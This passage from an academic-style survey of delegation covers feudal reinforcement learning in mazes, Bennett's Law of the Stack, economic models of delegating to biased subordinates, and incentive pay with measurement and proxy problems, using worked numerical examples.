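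This has two advantages. Subordinates can become good at moving around the maze before anyone has found the goal, since they get feedback from each completed order. Managers can also learn from their own mistakes because their subordinates obey them. If subordinates ignored "east" whenever they expected to do better in the west, a manager could never find out whether "east" had been a good order.

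A feudal subordinate continues with a bad order until the agent crosses a boundary at the manager's level, when the manager can replace it. The coffee process similarly kept pursuing its delegated goal after the reason for it had gone. The damage from a mistaken order therefore depends partly on the size of the delegated task. All this assumes that subordinates learn to seek exactly what the reward was meant to encourage, which training does not guarantee.

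*Information hiding* keeps each level's problem small by limiting what that level must know. A manager sees the maze only at the level of detail at which it sets tasks. Its subordinate does not know what order the manager received, and the manager's superior does not know how the manager carried it out. A manager still needs to know when its subordinate has completed a task and roughly how much effort the task took.

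#### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton compared the program with ordinary Q-learning in a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a barrier. After various amounts of training, they measured the average number of steps to the goal from all possible starting squares. They then moved the goal and let both programs learn again.

The feudal program was slower at first. It wasted many small moves that carried out no order from above, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in unsuitable places. Later it learned much faster than the ordinary program, because it could decide that the goal was in some distant part of the maze and go straight there. When the goal moved, the feudal program was again slower at first, because it kept searching the old place, and faster later, because its lower managers had already learned how to get around.

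Dayan and Hinton report the results as a graph and warn that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters, so the size of the advantage means little. The reason for the advantage is more convincing: the ordinary program had learned only how to reach one target, while the feudal one could also carry out moves that the current target did not require. Their tests on mazes of different sizes suggested that the feudal program overtakes the ordinary one sooner on more complex tasks.

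That flexibility requires each subordinate to learn every task its manager might set, including useless ones, so Dayan and Hinton recommend the method mainly for environments where tasks change. Dividing the maze into quarters also led to some poor choices, such as going north from a square where south was better. More seriously, a high-level manager may see too little detail to predict what will happen next, which can make the problem impossible to solve. Robertson (2005), in *Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Balance Conflicting Sub-Problems*, found feudal learning hard to adapt to a more complex grid world, and inefficient there. Dayan and Hinton's maze suited the method unusually well because nearby squares form natural areas.

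Reward hiding has certain advantages, but two levels can cooperate without it. Dayan and Hinton describe work by J. W. Jameson on a program that balances an upright pole. In one version, the lower part received more reward the more closely it followed the upper part's commands. In another, both parts received the same reward from the world. Both versions kept the pole up for long periods.

### Options and feudal networks

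In the late 1990s, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh developed a more general way to delegate, the *options* framework. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. "Leave the room" could be an option that starts anywhere in the room and stops in the corridor. If an option *o* starts in state *s*, runs for *k* steps and ends in state *s′*, the controller can learn its value from

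Q(*s*, *o*) ← Q(*s*, *o*) + α[*r* + γᵏ max Q(*s′*, *o′*) − Q(*s*, *o*)]

Here *r* is the discounted reward collected while the option runs, α sets how fast the estimate changes, γ is the discount for each step of delay, and the maximum is taken over the options *o′* available at the end. The controller learns from the whole trip at once, without having to evaluate every step. However, an option's rule could be as rigid as the coffee script, in which case the controller has delegated a routine rather than a goal.

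Feudal networks, a design from 2017, applied Dayan and Hinton's idea to neural networks that learn to play video games. A manager sets a direction in the network's internal description of the game, and a worker chooses the actions. The design relaxes reward hiding by rewarding the worker partly for following the manager and partly for the points it scores. The worker therefore has some reason to ignore a bad order, but the manager can learn less about the order from the worker's success or failure.

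### Bennett's Law of the Stack

In all these designs, the controller learns to use whatever its subordinates can do. Bennett argues that subordinates also limit how well the levels above them can adapt. He distinguishes delegating work from delegating control. A computer delegates work to its graphics processor, but the processor does nothing once it is removed from the computer. A living cell can pursue goals without instructions from the rest of the body. In Bennett's view, biological systems learn from fewer examples and with less energy than AI partly because they can adapt at every level, from cells upwards, while most computers adapt only in their software.

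In his proof, a *program* is a set of possible states of the world, such as all the states in which a certain lamp is on. The *vocabulary* of a layer is the finite set of programs it can express. A *statement* is a set of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together. A *policy* is a statement the system commits to, and its *completions* are all the statements that contain it, including the policy itself. The *weakness* of a policy is the number of its completions, so a weaker policy can be extended in more ways.

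Suppose a greenhouse's lower layer can express "lamp on", "window open" and "heating on" in any combination. A policy that fixes none of these has 2³ = 8 completions. Fixing "lamp on" leaves 4, also fixing "window open" leaves 2, and fixing all three leaves 1.

A *task* specifies which outputs are correct for each input, and a policy is correct if it allows exactly those outputs. Bennett measures a layer's room for adaptation by the *utility* of its task:

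ε = max (|Ext(π)| − |O|)

The maximum is over the correct policies π, |Ext(π)| is the number of completions of π, and |O| is the number of correct outputs. Each completion of the lower layer's policy supplies one program for the vocabulary of the layer above. If *W* is the weakness of the lower policy, the Law of the Stack states that the layer above must satisfy

ε + |O| ≤ 2ᵂ

The proof is by counting. The upper layer has at most *W* programs, so there are at most 2ᵂ ways to select from them. Every completion of an upper policy is one of those selections, so no policy can have more than 2ᵂ completions. In the greenhouse, the limit is 256 if the lower layer fixes no programs, 16 if it fixes one, 4 if it fixes two and 2 if it fixes three.

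The theorem is correct given these definitions, but it doesn't fully support Bennett's claim that greater utility in the upper layer requires a weaker policy in the lower layer. The inequality implies this only when the upper layer is already at its limit. If the limit is 256 and the upper layer has reached 50, the inequality allows it to improve without any change in the lower layer.

The count also includes duplicates, so a larger count doesn't necessarily mean that the greenhouse can do more. When the lower layer fixes the lamp and the window, its two completions give the upper layer the programs "lamp and window" and "lamp, window and heating". Selecting the second program alone describes the same states as selecting both, but Bennett counts these as two statements.

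The theorem also does not show that a fixed lower layer is narrow. A general-purpose computer chip never changes its instruction set, but it allows an enormous variety of programs, in the ordinary sense of the word. Its limit may be so high that software never reaches it. Bennett also acknowledges that more freedom can make correct policies harder to find.

To connect weakness with adaptability, he relies on separate proofs that weaker policies generalise better. He also cites experiments in which a system that preferred weaker policies outperformed one that preferred simpler policies by 110 to 500 per cent. These results concern which policy a learner should choose, and do not compare systems that delegate more with those that delegate less.

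#### When control leaves no common policy

Bennett's second argument for delegation concerns divergence more directly. Parts can act as a whole only if at least one policy is acceptable to all of them. Suppose one army unit can use roads A or B and another can use B or C. They can travel together only on B. If headquarters closes B, each unit can still move, but they have no road in common. Bennett calls such a system *over-constrained*. The whole breaks up, and any parts that keep functioning do so alone or in smaller groups.

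He compares this to cancer, in which cells cut off from the body's signals return to more primitive goals. The comparison illustrates the definition but does not explain how tumours arise. Still, the argument gives a cause of divergence that is missing from the coffee story. The army units have not changed their goals, and neither wants to defeat headquarters. Headquarters separated them by adding a rule, so a controller that responded with more rules could make matters worse.

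#### Bennett's cases

Bennett's biological evidence includes an organoid, a collection of cells grown in a laboratory, that learned the video game *Pong* from fewer examples than conventional reinforcement learning programs needed. He notes that people had carefully tuned the system and that such results depend heavily on the conditions they impose. The organoid and the programs are also very different kinds of learner, so the comparison cannot show that delegation is why the organoid needed fewer examples.

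Bennett's military example is Nordbat 2, a peacekeeping force in Bosnia in the early 1990s. It followed *mission command*, in which superiors communicate the purpose of an operation and a few limits, and officers on the ground decide the rest, even bending orders when the mission requires it. Bennett reports that Nordbat 2 was substantially more effective than Dutch forces in the same region, which followed stricter rules. The forces could also have differed in many other ways, however, and Bennett offers the case as an illustration, not as evidence for the theorem.

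The economic case for delegation is Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge. His argument doesn't depend on Bennett's theorem, which adds little to it because Bennett's model does not explicitly represent resources or how they accumulate. Bennett proposes testing his theory with simulations that vary how many decisions the parts make locally and measure how well the whole copes with sudden change.

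Mission command also differs from feudal learning in that its officers know the purpose behind their orders, so they can abandon an order that no longer serves it. Subordinates in feudal learning receive only the order. Dayan and Hinton recognise that a subordinate could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it had access to the higher task. But if every subordinate had to take account of everything above it, each would face a problem as large as the one the controller had divided up.

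## Letting an informed subordinate decide

A controller that wants to use a driver's knowledge of the roads has to accept some of the driver's preference for scenic routes. The economist Bengt Holmström formalized this problem in 1977. In his model, a controller delegates a decision to a better-informed subordinate and can control it only by limiting the options the subordinate may choose from.

Suppose the head of a company has to set the budget for a new office, somewhere between nothing and £1 million. The right amount depends on local conditions that only the office manager knows. The manager always wants £200,000 more than the right amount, and the head knows this. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) uses a similar example, because managers often want to invest more than owners do.

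In the standard version, the right budget in millions is a number *t*, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The head wants the budget *y* to equal *t*, the manager wants it to equal *t* + *b*, and neither can pay the other. The *bias* *b* is the distance between the decision the subordinate prefers and the one the controller would prefer with the same information. In this example, *b* is 0.2. The head's loss is (*y* − *t*)² and the manager's is (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so one large error produces more loss than several small ones that add up to it.

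### Four ways to set the budget

If the head decides alone, her best choice is the middle of the range, £500,000. The average squared distance between *t* and 1/2 is 1/12, about 0.083.

She could instead ask the manager for advice. Economists call this *cheap talk* when the advice is free to give, nobody can check it, and the listener has not promised how she will act on it. If the head believed whatever the manager told her, he would add £200,000. If she subtracted £200,000 to correct for this, he would add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an adviser can be believed only when the advice is vague. In effect, he reports only which of several intervals *t* lies in.

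With two intervals, the manager says "low" when *t* is below some dividing line *a* and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the head sets the budget at the middle of the lower interval, *a*/2. On hearing "high", she sets it at (1 + *a*)/2. The manager has no reason to lie only if, when *t* is exactly *a*, his ideal budget lies halfway between the two:

*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], which gives *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*

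With *b* = 0.2, the dividing line is at 0.1. The manager says "low" only if the office needs less than £100,000, and the head then gives it £50,000. Otherwise he says "high" and she gives it £550,000. An interval of width *w* contains *t* with probability *w* and leaves an average squared error of *w*²/12, so the head's loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. A third interval requires a bias below 1/12. With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two intervals are impossible and the advice is worthless. The head's loss could also be higher than 0.061, because there is always another equilibrium in which the manager talks at random and she ignores him.

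Under full delegation, the manager chooses *t* + *b*. This is always £200,000 away from what the head wanted, so her loss is *b*² = 0.04.

Finally, she can let the manager choose any budget up to a cap *c*. He chooses the cap whenever *t* is above *c* − *b*, and in those cases the right budget is on average (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. The head does best when the cap equals that average, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*, or £800,000.

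When *t* is below 1 − 2*b*, the cap makes no difference and the manager overspends by *b*, which contributes (1 − 2*b*)*b*² to the loss. In the remaining cases, *t* runs from *b* below the cap to *b* above it, which contributes 2*b*³/3. The total loss is *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, or about 0.029.

| Arrangement | Head's expected loss | At *b* = 0.2 | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head decides alone | 1/12 | 0.083 | £289,000 |
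| Head asks for advice, two intervals | 1/48 + *b*² | 0.061 | £247,000 |
| Manager decides freely | *b*² | 0.040 | £200,000 |
| Manager decides up to 1 − *b* | *b*² − (4/3)*b*³ | 0.029 | £171,000 |

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that no binding rule, even one that uses lotteries, beats the cap in this model. A lottery can make honesty more attractive to the manager, but the head always loses more from the added randomness than she gains from the honesty. Once the bias reaches 1/2, the best rule is to ignore the manager and choose 1/2.

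The best rule therefore allows a good deal of divergence. Whenever the office needs less than £600,000, which happens 60 per cent of the time, the manager gets the extra £200,000 he wanted. The head could prevent some of this by lowering the cap, but she would lose more by underfunding offices that need a lot. The manager also prefers the cap to giving advice, because his expected loss under the cap is (2*b*)³/3, or about 0.021, compared with 0.101 when the head asks him and then decides for herself.

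A controller with a predictive goal would prefer full delegation, even though the cap gets the head better budgets. Under full delegation, the head can subtract £200,000 from whatever the manager picks and learn exactly what the office needed. Under the cap, if the manager picks £800,000, the head learns only that the office needed at least £600,000.

### Whether to delegate or ask

Full delegation is better than deciding alone if *b*² is less than 1/12, the variance of *t*. The bias must therefore be smaller than the standard deviation of *t*, which is about 0.289. If the right budget could fall anywhere in a range of £2 million, the head could tolerate twice the bias, about £577,000. The cap is better than deciding alone for any bias below 1/2.

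Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared full delegation with asking for advice. He found that a controller does better to give up the decision than to ask, unless the conflict is large compared with the controller's uncertainty. The office example is even more favourable to delegation. With *N* intervals, advice leaves the head with a loss of

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3

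For two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least *b*². So whenever the manager's advice is worth anything, the head would do better to let him decide. If she asks for his advice instead, she keeps the power to correct him, but he knows she will correct him and so tells her less.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the controller worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is probably because a manager who can be vetoed proposes what will pass, so his proposal reflects local conditions less closely.

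In some cases, the head in Dessein's model does best to delegate to an intermediary. Suppose the manager's bias is 0.28, so that full delegation is barely better for the head than deciding alone (a loss of 0.078 against 0.083). The head could instead give the decision to a deputy with a bias of 0.14. The deputy asks the manager for advice, which can be informative because the two disagree by only 0.14. The head's loss falls to about 0.060. At the original bias of 0.2, a deputy helps much less. The best deputy has a bias of about 0.145, close enough to the manager's for advice with three intervals, and the head's loss is about 0.038, compared with 0.040 if the manager decides.

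A mediator can also help a head who cannot commit herself to a rule. Suppose the manager reports to a mediator, who can only recommend a budget to the head. If the office needs less than £200,000, the mediator recommends £200,000. If it needs more, the mediator recommends £600,000 fifteen times out of sixteen and £200,000 otherwise. Each recommendation equals the average budget the office needs in the cases where the head hears it, so she has no reason to depart from it. Her loss is 0.053, which is between her losses under ordinary advice and full delegation.

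This works because the mediator occasionally gives a false "low". Since some offices with a low recommendation are needy, the head is willing to give every office with that recommendation £200,000 instead of £50,000, and a manager with modest needs has less reason to exaggerate. Goltsman and colleagues prove that every optimal mediator must add noise when the bias is below 1/2. A mediator who only passed on or withheld information would not help, since the manager could do that himself.

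### Formal and real authority

So far, the manager has known the right budget from the start, and the head has been unable to find it out. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), both parties start out ignorant and both can investigate. Aghion and Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. Shareholders, for instance, have formal authority over a board of directors, but the board may be dominated by top executives, who often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

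In the model, several projects look alike until somebody investigates them, and some would be disastrous. The controller learns what they are all worth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise its probability by working harder. Suppose the controller has kept formal authority. If it learns what the projects are worth, it picks the one that is best for itself. If only the subordinate learns this, the subordinate has real authority, because it proposes its own favourite and the controller agrees. The controller agrees because it expects to gain something from the proposal and might pick a disastrous project if it chose blindly.

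Let *s* be what the subordinate gains from its favourite project, β the fraction of *s* it expects from the controller's favourite, and *g*(*e*) the cost of its effort. Its expected payoff is

*E*β*s* + (1 − *E*)*es* − *g*(*e*)

The subordinate's discoveries matter only when the controller has found nothing, which is why *e* is multiplied by 1 − *E*. The subordinate works until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

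(1 − *E*)*s* = *g*′(*e*)

If the controller checks more, *E* rises and the left side falls, because the subordinate's work is more likely to be wasted. Each additional unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, so the subordinate reduces its effort until the two sides are equal again.

Some made-up numbers show how costly this can be. Let *s* = 2 and *g*(*e*) = *e*², so that *e* = 1 − *E*. Suppose the controller gains 1 from its own favourite project and 0.8 on average from the subordinate's. Its expected gain, before the cost of checking, is

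*E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)²

A controller that never checks gets 0.8, while one that finds out half the time gets only 0.7, even if checking takes no effort. Checking is better than leaving the subordinate alone only if the controller finds out more than three-quarters of the time.

It may be hard for the controller to leave the subordinate alone. Even when the subordinate is working hard, the controller can gain by investigating, because its own favourite is worth 1 rather than 0.8. A promise not to look is therefore not very believable. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an organisation can solve this by giving each superior more subordinates than she can properly supervise. In their model it is always optimal to have somewhat too many. The last one hired would not be worth the attention they need if hiring them did not encourage the others. A superior could also save on supervision by promising to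 work less, but nobody would believe her. She might also build a reputation for intervening only in important matters.

A more drastic solution is to give the subordinate formal authority. The controller's discoveries then matter only if the subordinate has found nothing, and the condition for effort becomes

(1 − β*E*)*s* = *g*′(*e*)

With β = 0.5 and the controller still informed half the time, delegating raises the subordinate's chance of becoming informed from 0.5 to 0.75. The controller's expected gain rises from 0.7 to 0.725, although it can no longer insist on its own favourite. In the full model, the controller also investigates less after delegating, which saves it some work and encourages the subordinate to investigate more.

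Delegation can also affect what the subordinate tells the controller. Suppose the subordinate knows something that would make the controller's investigation easier. If the controller can overrule it, the subordinate will share this information only if β is greater than *e*, meaning it expects more from the controller's success than from getting its own way. A capable subordinate with very different aims will therefore keep quiet. If the subordinate has formal authority, it can share the information safely, because nobody can use the information to overrule it.

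For similar reasons, Aghion and Tirole expect controllers to delegate decisions that matter little to them and a great deal to their subordinates. They think this fits how companies behave. Division managers often decide on purchasing and short-term investment, while headquarters keeps control of advertising and bargaining with unions, which affect the rest of the firm. They present this as casual evidence and admit that real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often superiors overrule their staff would not be enough, because people do not propose things they expect their superiors to reject.

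The argument against checking applies only to a subordinate who has to discover what to do. If both sides already know what would be wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, more checking makes the subordinate behave better.

#### A use for bias

A controller can also encourage a subordinate to investigate by changing which decisions it permits. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) study a subordinate that must spend effort to learn *t* and may fail. They find that if the bias is small, the best set of permitted decisions has a gap around the decision the subordinate would make if it learned nothing.

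Suppose an office manager shares the head's aims exactly. If he learns nothing, he wants to spend £500,000. The head can make learning nothing worse for him by forbidding him to spend any amount between £400,000 and £600,000. But this hurts her too, because a manager who has learned nothing then misses her best guess by £100,000, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to her loss.

A manager with a bias of £40,000 wants £540,000 when he is ignorant. If the gap also moves up by £40,000, to between £440,000 and £640,000, both ends are again £100,000 from what he wants, so he has just as much reason to investigate. But if he settles for £440,000, he is only £60,000 from the head's best guess, and her extra loss is 0.0036. The bias then reduces her loss by 0.0064 when he is ignorant and increases it by 0.0016 when he is informed. It benefits her overall if he fails to learn *t* more than a fifth of the time.

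Ball and Gao prove that, for a range of costs, a slightly biased subordinate is better than an unbiased one. In their main example, the controller never wants a bias above about 0.045, though delegating to an informed subordinate would be worthwhile with a bias of up to 0.5.

### When the assumptions fail

The £800,000 cap depends on the assumption that every right budget is equally likely. Suppose instead that the office nearly always needs £300,000 and occasionally needs £750,000. The head can limit the manager to those two amounts. When the office needs £300,000, the manager would like £500,000, but he picks £300,000 because it is closer to that than £750,000 is. He picks £750,000 when the office needs it, so the head loses nothing. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) work out the best set of permitted decisions for general distributions and show that it is one unbroken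 range when the two parties' preferences are close enough.

The head also needs to know the size of the bias. If she sets the cap at £800,000 and the manager wants £400,000 too much, her loss is 0.088, slightly more than if she had never consulted him. Not knowing the direction of the bias does much less harm. If the manager wants either £200,000 too much or £200,000 too little, she can allow any budget from £200,000 to £800,000. A manager who wants too much never wants less than £200,000, and one who wants too little never wants more than £800,000, so each is constrained by only one of the limits. Her loss is 0.029 in both cases.

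The controller may also be unsure how much the subordinate will understand. Kováč and Krähmer (2013), in *Optimal Sequential Delegation*, consider a subordinate that privately knows how well it can interpret information it will receive later. The controller can offer several sets of permitted decisions. The subordinate picks a set first, then picks a decision from it once the information arrives. Its choice of set reveals something about its ability.

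#### Limits nobody can enforce

A cap also works only if the head keeps her word. Suppose the manager asks for £500,000. She can infer that the office needs £300,000 and will want to cut the budget to that. If he expects this, he will ask for more, and they are back to cheap talk, with a loss of 0.061 instead of 0.029. She is tempted only when he asks for less than the cap. When he asks for the full £800,000, the office needs that much on average, so she has nothing to gain by changing it.

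In *Relational Delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek examine what happens if the controller faces the same kind of decision again and again, with a new subordinate each time who knows how earlier ones fared. Overruling one manager gains the head 0.04 today. If later managers then stop trusting her and she has to rely on advice, she loses 0.061 − 0.029, or about 0.032, on every later decision. Let δ be how much she values the next decision compared with this one. She keeps her word if

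0.04 ≤ 0.0315 × δ/(1 − δ)

which requires δ to be at least 0.56. A less patient head needs some other arrangement. She might give the decision away for good, for example by outsourcing it, and accept a loss of 0.04. Alonso and Matouschek find that outsourcing of this kind can be optimal only for a controller that is impatient enough. They also find that if the bias is small, a cap is best for almost all common distributions.

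#### More than one decision

Having several decisions to make at once can help even more. Suppose the manager sets budgets for three offices whose needs are unrelated, and the head fixes only the total, at £1.5 million. The manager would like an extra £200,000 for every office, but he cannot raise all three budgets, so his bias cancels out. He starts from what each office needs, then adjusts every budget by the same amount so that they add up to the total. With *n* offices the head's loss per office is 1/(12*n*), whatever the bias. This is 0.028 for three offices, a little better than with three separate caps, and 0.008 for ten. The method fails if the manager favours one office over the others. It also works badly if all the offices tend to need more at the same time, because the total would be too small in those years.

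Payments between the two parties can change who should decide. If the manager's bias is 0.3, his advice is worthless, and delegating would raise the head's loss from 0.083 to 0.090, so she would rather decide alone. But delegating would reduce the manager's loss from 0.173 to zero. If both losses are measured in money, he could compensate her for letting him decide and still be much better off. Foerster and Habermacher (2025) show that side payments lead to delegation in cases like this one. They also find that if the parties can agree on limits to the subordinate's choices as well as on payments, the controller keeps the decision only when the subordinate's advice would be informative.

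## Pay, measurement and layers of management in firms

A cap can stop a manager from choosing too large a budget, but it cannot make anyone work hard or take care. Firms rely on pay and supervision for that. Economists have studied how well these work and why firms have employees at all.

Ronald Coase raised the second question in 1937. An entrepreneur who needs letters typed could buy each one from whoever offers the best price that day, but finding typists, comparing prices and agreeing terms for every letter takes time. Coase argued that firms exist because one long contract can replace many short ones. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his description of this contract, in which the employee agrees, in return for pay, to obey the entrepreneur's directions "within certain limits". Simon later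 called these limits the worker's area of acceptance. For example, a typist will type whichever letter the boss picks, but will probably refuse to mend the roof.

Coase argued that a firm grows until organising one more piece of work inside it costs as much as buying that work outside. Inside work is costly partly because employees and managers have their own goals. An owner-manager who sells 40 per cent of the shares in his firm pays only 60p of every pound it spends on a grander office, so he is likely to want a grander one than before. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) called the costs of such conflicts *agency costs*. They included what the controller spends on monitoring, what the subordinate spends on reassuring the controller, and the loss from any remaining divergence. If an owner spends £3,000 a year on audits, the manager spends £1,000 on guarantees of good conduct, and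 the manager's decisions still cost the owner £4,000, the agency costs are £8,000. If another £2,000 of auditing would prevent only £1,000 of the remaining loss, the owner is better off accepting that loss.

### The standard incentive contract

The simplest model of incentive pay is a special case of the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker's output is effort *e* plus noise with mean zero and variance *v*. The controller sees the output but not the effort, so a bad month may mean laziness or bad luck. The worker receives a fixed sum *f* plus a share *s* of the output. Effort costs the worker *ce*²/2, so each additional unit is harder than the last.

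The worker also dislikes risk, to a degree *r*, and values an uncertain income at its average minus *r*/2 times its variance. Since the variance of the pay is *s*²*v*, the job is worth

*f* + *se* − *ce*²/2 − *rs*²*v*/2

to the worker, who increases effort until another unit costs as much as it earns. At that point *ce* = *s*, so *e* = *s*/*c*. The controller does not mind risk and gets *e* − *f* − *se* on average. When we add the two together, the payments cancel out, and the joint surplus is

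*e* − *ce*²/2 − *rs*²*v*/2

The fixed sum only divides this surplus between the two parties. Putting *s*/*c* in place of *e* and looking for the maximum gives the best share:

*s* = 1/(1 + *rcv*)

With *r* = 2, *c* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, the best share is one half. The table compares that share with the two extremes and with the ideal case, in which the controller could see effort and pay for it directly.

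| Arrangement | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage (*s* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the output (*s* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| All the output (*s* = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Effort visible | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best contract therefore produces half the ideal effort and half the ideal surplus. Of the missing 0.25, half is the cost of the risk the worker bears and half is the net value of work left undone. None of it goes to the worker. If the worker's next best option is worth nothing, the controller can set *f* at zero, and the worker's pay of 0.25 just covers the costs of effort and risk.

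If the worker did not mind risk, the best share would be 1. The worker would keep everything and pay the controller a fixed fee, as some taxi drivers do when they rent a cab, and the two parties' interests would no longer diverge. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the same contract, with a share below 1, can also result if the worker can manipulate the measure. Suppose the worker can add padding *m* to the reported output at a personal cost of *m*²/(2*h*), where a larger *h* makes padding easier. The worker pads until *m* = *hs*. This wastes *hs*²/2, which replaces the cost of risk in the calculation, so the best share is 1/(1 + *ch*). If *c* and *h* are both 1, the best share is again one half, and half of the reported output is fake.

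The formula assumes that pay rises in a straight line with output. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown earlier that such a contract is best when the worker can keep adjusting effort while watching output accumulate. They think the model fits pay over a month or a year better than pay over a career.

### Paying for part of the job

Most jobs include several tasks, some harder to measure than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers can raise scores by drilling basic skills, but they may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching pupils to write well. The test score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of what the controller cares about.

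Suppose a teacher is happy to spend ten hours a week preparing lessons and does not mind how the time is split between drill and discussion. The school needs both, and the value of the lessons is √(drill hours × discussion hours). When the teacher is paid a fixed wage, the head asks for five hours of each, and the value is √(5 × 5) = 5. If the school then introduces even a small bonus for test scores, an hour of drill pays more than an hour of discussion and is no more tiring, so the teacher switches entirely to drill. Even if the bonus raises the total to 12 hours, the value falls to √(12 × 0) = 0.

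A fixed wage is best here even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly and the teacher does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a building contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. They suggest this explains why home improvement contracts rarely include penalties for lateness, although delays are common and unpleasant.

The result is this extreme because the two tasks compete fully for the same effort and the unmeasured one is indispensable. In a less extreme case, let effort on the measured task be worth 1 per unit and effort on the unmeasured task be worth *b*. Let *k* be the amount by which a unit of effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. If *c* is 1 and the worker does some of the unmeasured task without extra pay, the best share of the measured output is

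*s* = (1 − *bk*)/(1 + *rv*(1 − *k*²))

With *rv* = 1, as before, and tasks that do not affect each other (*k* = 0), the best share is still one half. If the tasks compete (*k* = 0.5), it falls to 0.29 when they are equally valuable and to zero when the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one. If doing one task makes the other easier (*k* = −0.5) and both are equally valuable, the best share rises to 0.86, because drill then also leads to some discussion.

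A controller can get more work on an unmeasured task by making the alternatives less attractive. Many offices ban personal phone calls, for example, which is easier than limiting their length. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect such rules to be strictest for employees whose work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission already has a reason to keep personal calls short, while an official on a fixed wage does not. The controller can also divide the work differently, so that one teacher does the drilling for a bonus and another leads the discussions for a fixed wage. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best division makes the jobs differ as much as possible in how easily the controller can measure them.

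The way fast-food chains paid people at the time gives the theory some support. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, kept at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually received no explicit incentives. A hired manager with a large sales bonus could let the kitchen deteriorate at the company's expense, whereas a franchisee who neglected it would damage their own property. This support is limited because people who buy a franchise may also differ from people who take a salaried job.

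#### A test in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, looked for the effect among 126 workers at five companies in Fujian, China. The workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarm devices. Managers recorded each worker's output but inspected at most 5 per cent of the products and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every product and recorded each worker's mistakes.

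After a period of normal work, half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then switched conditions. The targets averaged 24 per cent above normal output, and the bonuses added about 40 per cent to base pay.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised output by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent. Together, these averages imply about a sixth more products and twice as many mistakes. (The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9 per cent over normal.)

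The effect of the bonus depended on how the factory ordinarily paid its workers. Those on a flat hourly wage produced 29.0 per cent more, and their defect rate rose by 97.0 per cent. Those already on piece rates produced only 3.7 per cent more, and the change in their defect rate was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues (2018) report the same contrast in the published version. They say the bonus could not change much for piece-rate workers because they were already working close to their limit.

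The main comparison is convincing, because the same people worked with and without the bonus and did not know that anyone was checking quality. The contrast between the two pay systems is weaker evidence, because the factories had chosen their own systems and differed in other respects. The workers also knew that the bonus was temporary, which gave them less reason to worry about their reputation. The researchers did not examine whether the bonus was profitable, so a factory owner cannot use their results to decide which share to offer.

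Earlier studies mostly found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues suspect that this is because somebody could usually see the quality. In one well-known case, workers who installed windscreens for a piece rate had to replace faulty ones at their own expense. In another, a journal paid its referees to report on time, and they reported faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were no worse, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter. Holmstrom and Milgrom used the case of teachers to introduce the theory, but performance pay for teachers has worked better than the theory might suggest. In experiments in Kenya and India, it improved the results it rewarded without harming the other results the researchers measured. These experiments do not rule out harm to something like curiosity, which may be hard for researchers to measure too.

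### What gets lost between layers

A large firm has managers between the top and the shop floor, and something can go wrong at each handover. Oliver Williamson based a theory of firm size on this in 1967. He drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people copy a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and found that after eighteen copies it had become a recognisable cat.

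Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe Williamson's model, in which each subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of a superior's intentions. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 handovers, so *a*ⁿ⁻¹ of the original intention remains at the bottom. If 90 per cent survives each of five handovers, about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) remains.

The model explains why a profitable firm might stop growing. Suppose each manager has ten subordinates, every worker costs 1, and a worker who did exactly what the top wanted would produce 1.5. Each handover multiplies output per worker by 0.9. With one handover, ten workers each produce 1.35, for a total profit of 3.5 before the managers are paid. With three handovers, 1,000 workers each produce about 1.09, and the profit is about 94. With a fourth, 10,000 workers each produce only 0.98, less than they cost, so the firm loses money.

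Giving each manager fewer subordinates improves supervision but adds layers. A firm with 78,000 workers needs five handovers if each manager has ten subordinates and seven if each has five. If 90 per cent survives each handover, 59 per cent remains after five. Seven handovers are better only if the closer supervision raises the fraction that survives each one to at least 93 per cent.

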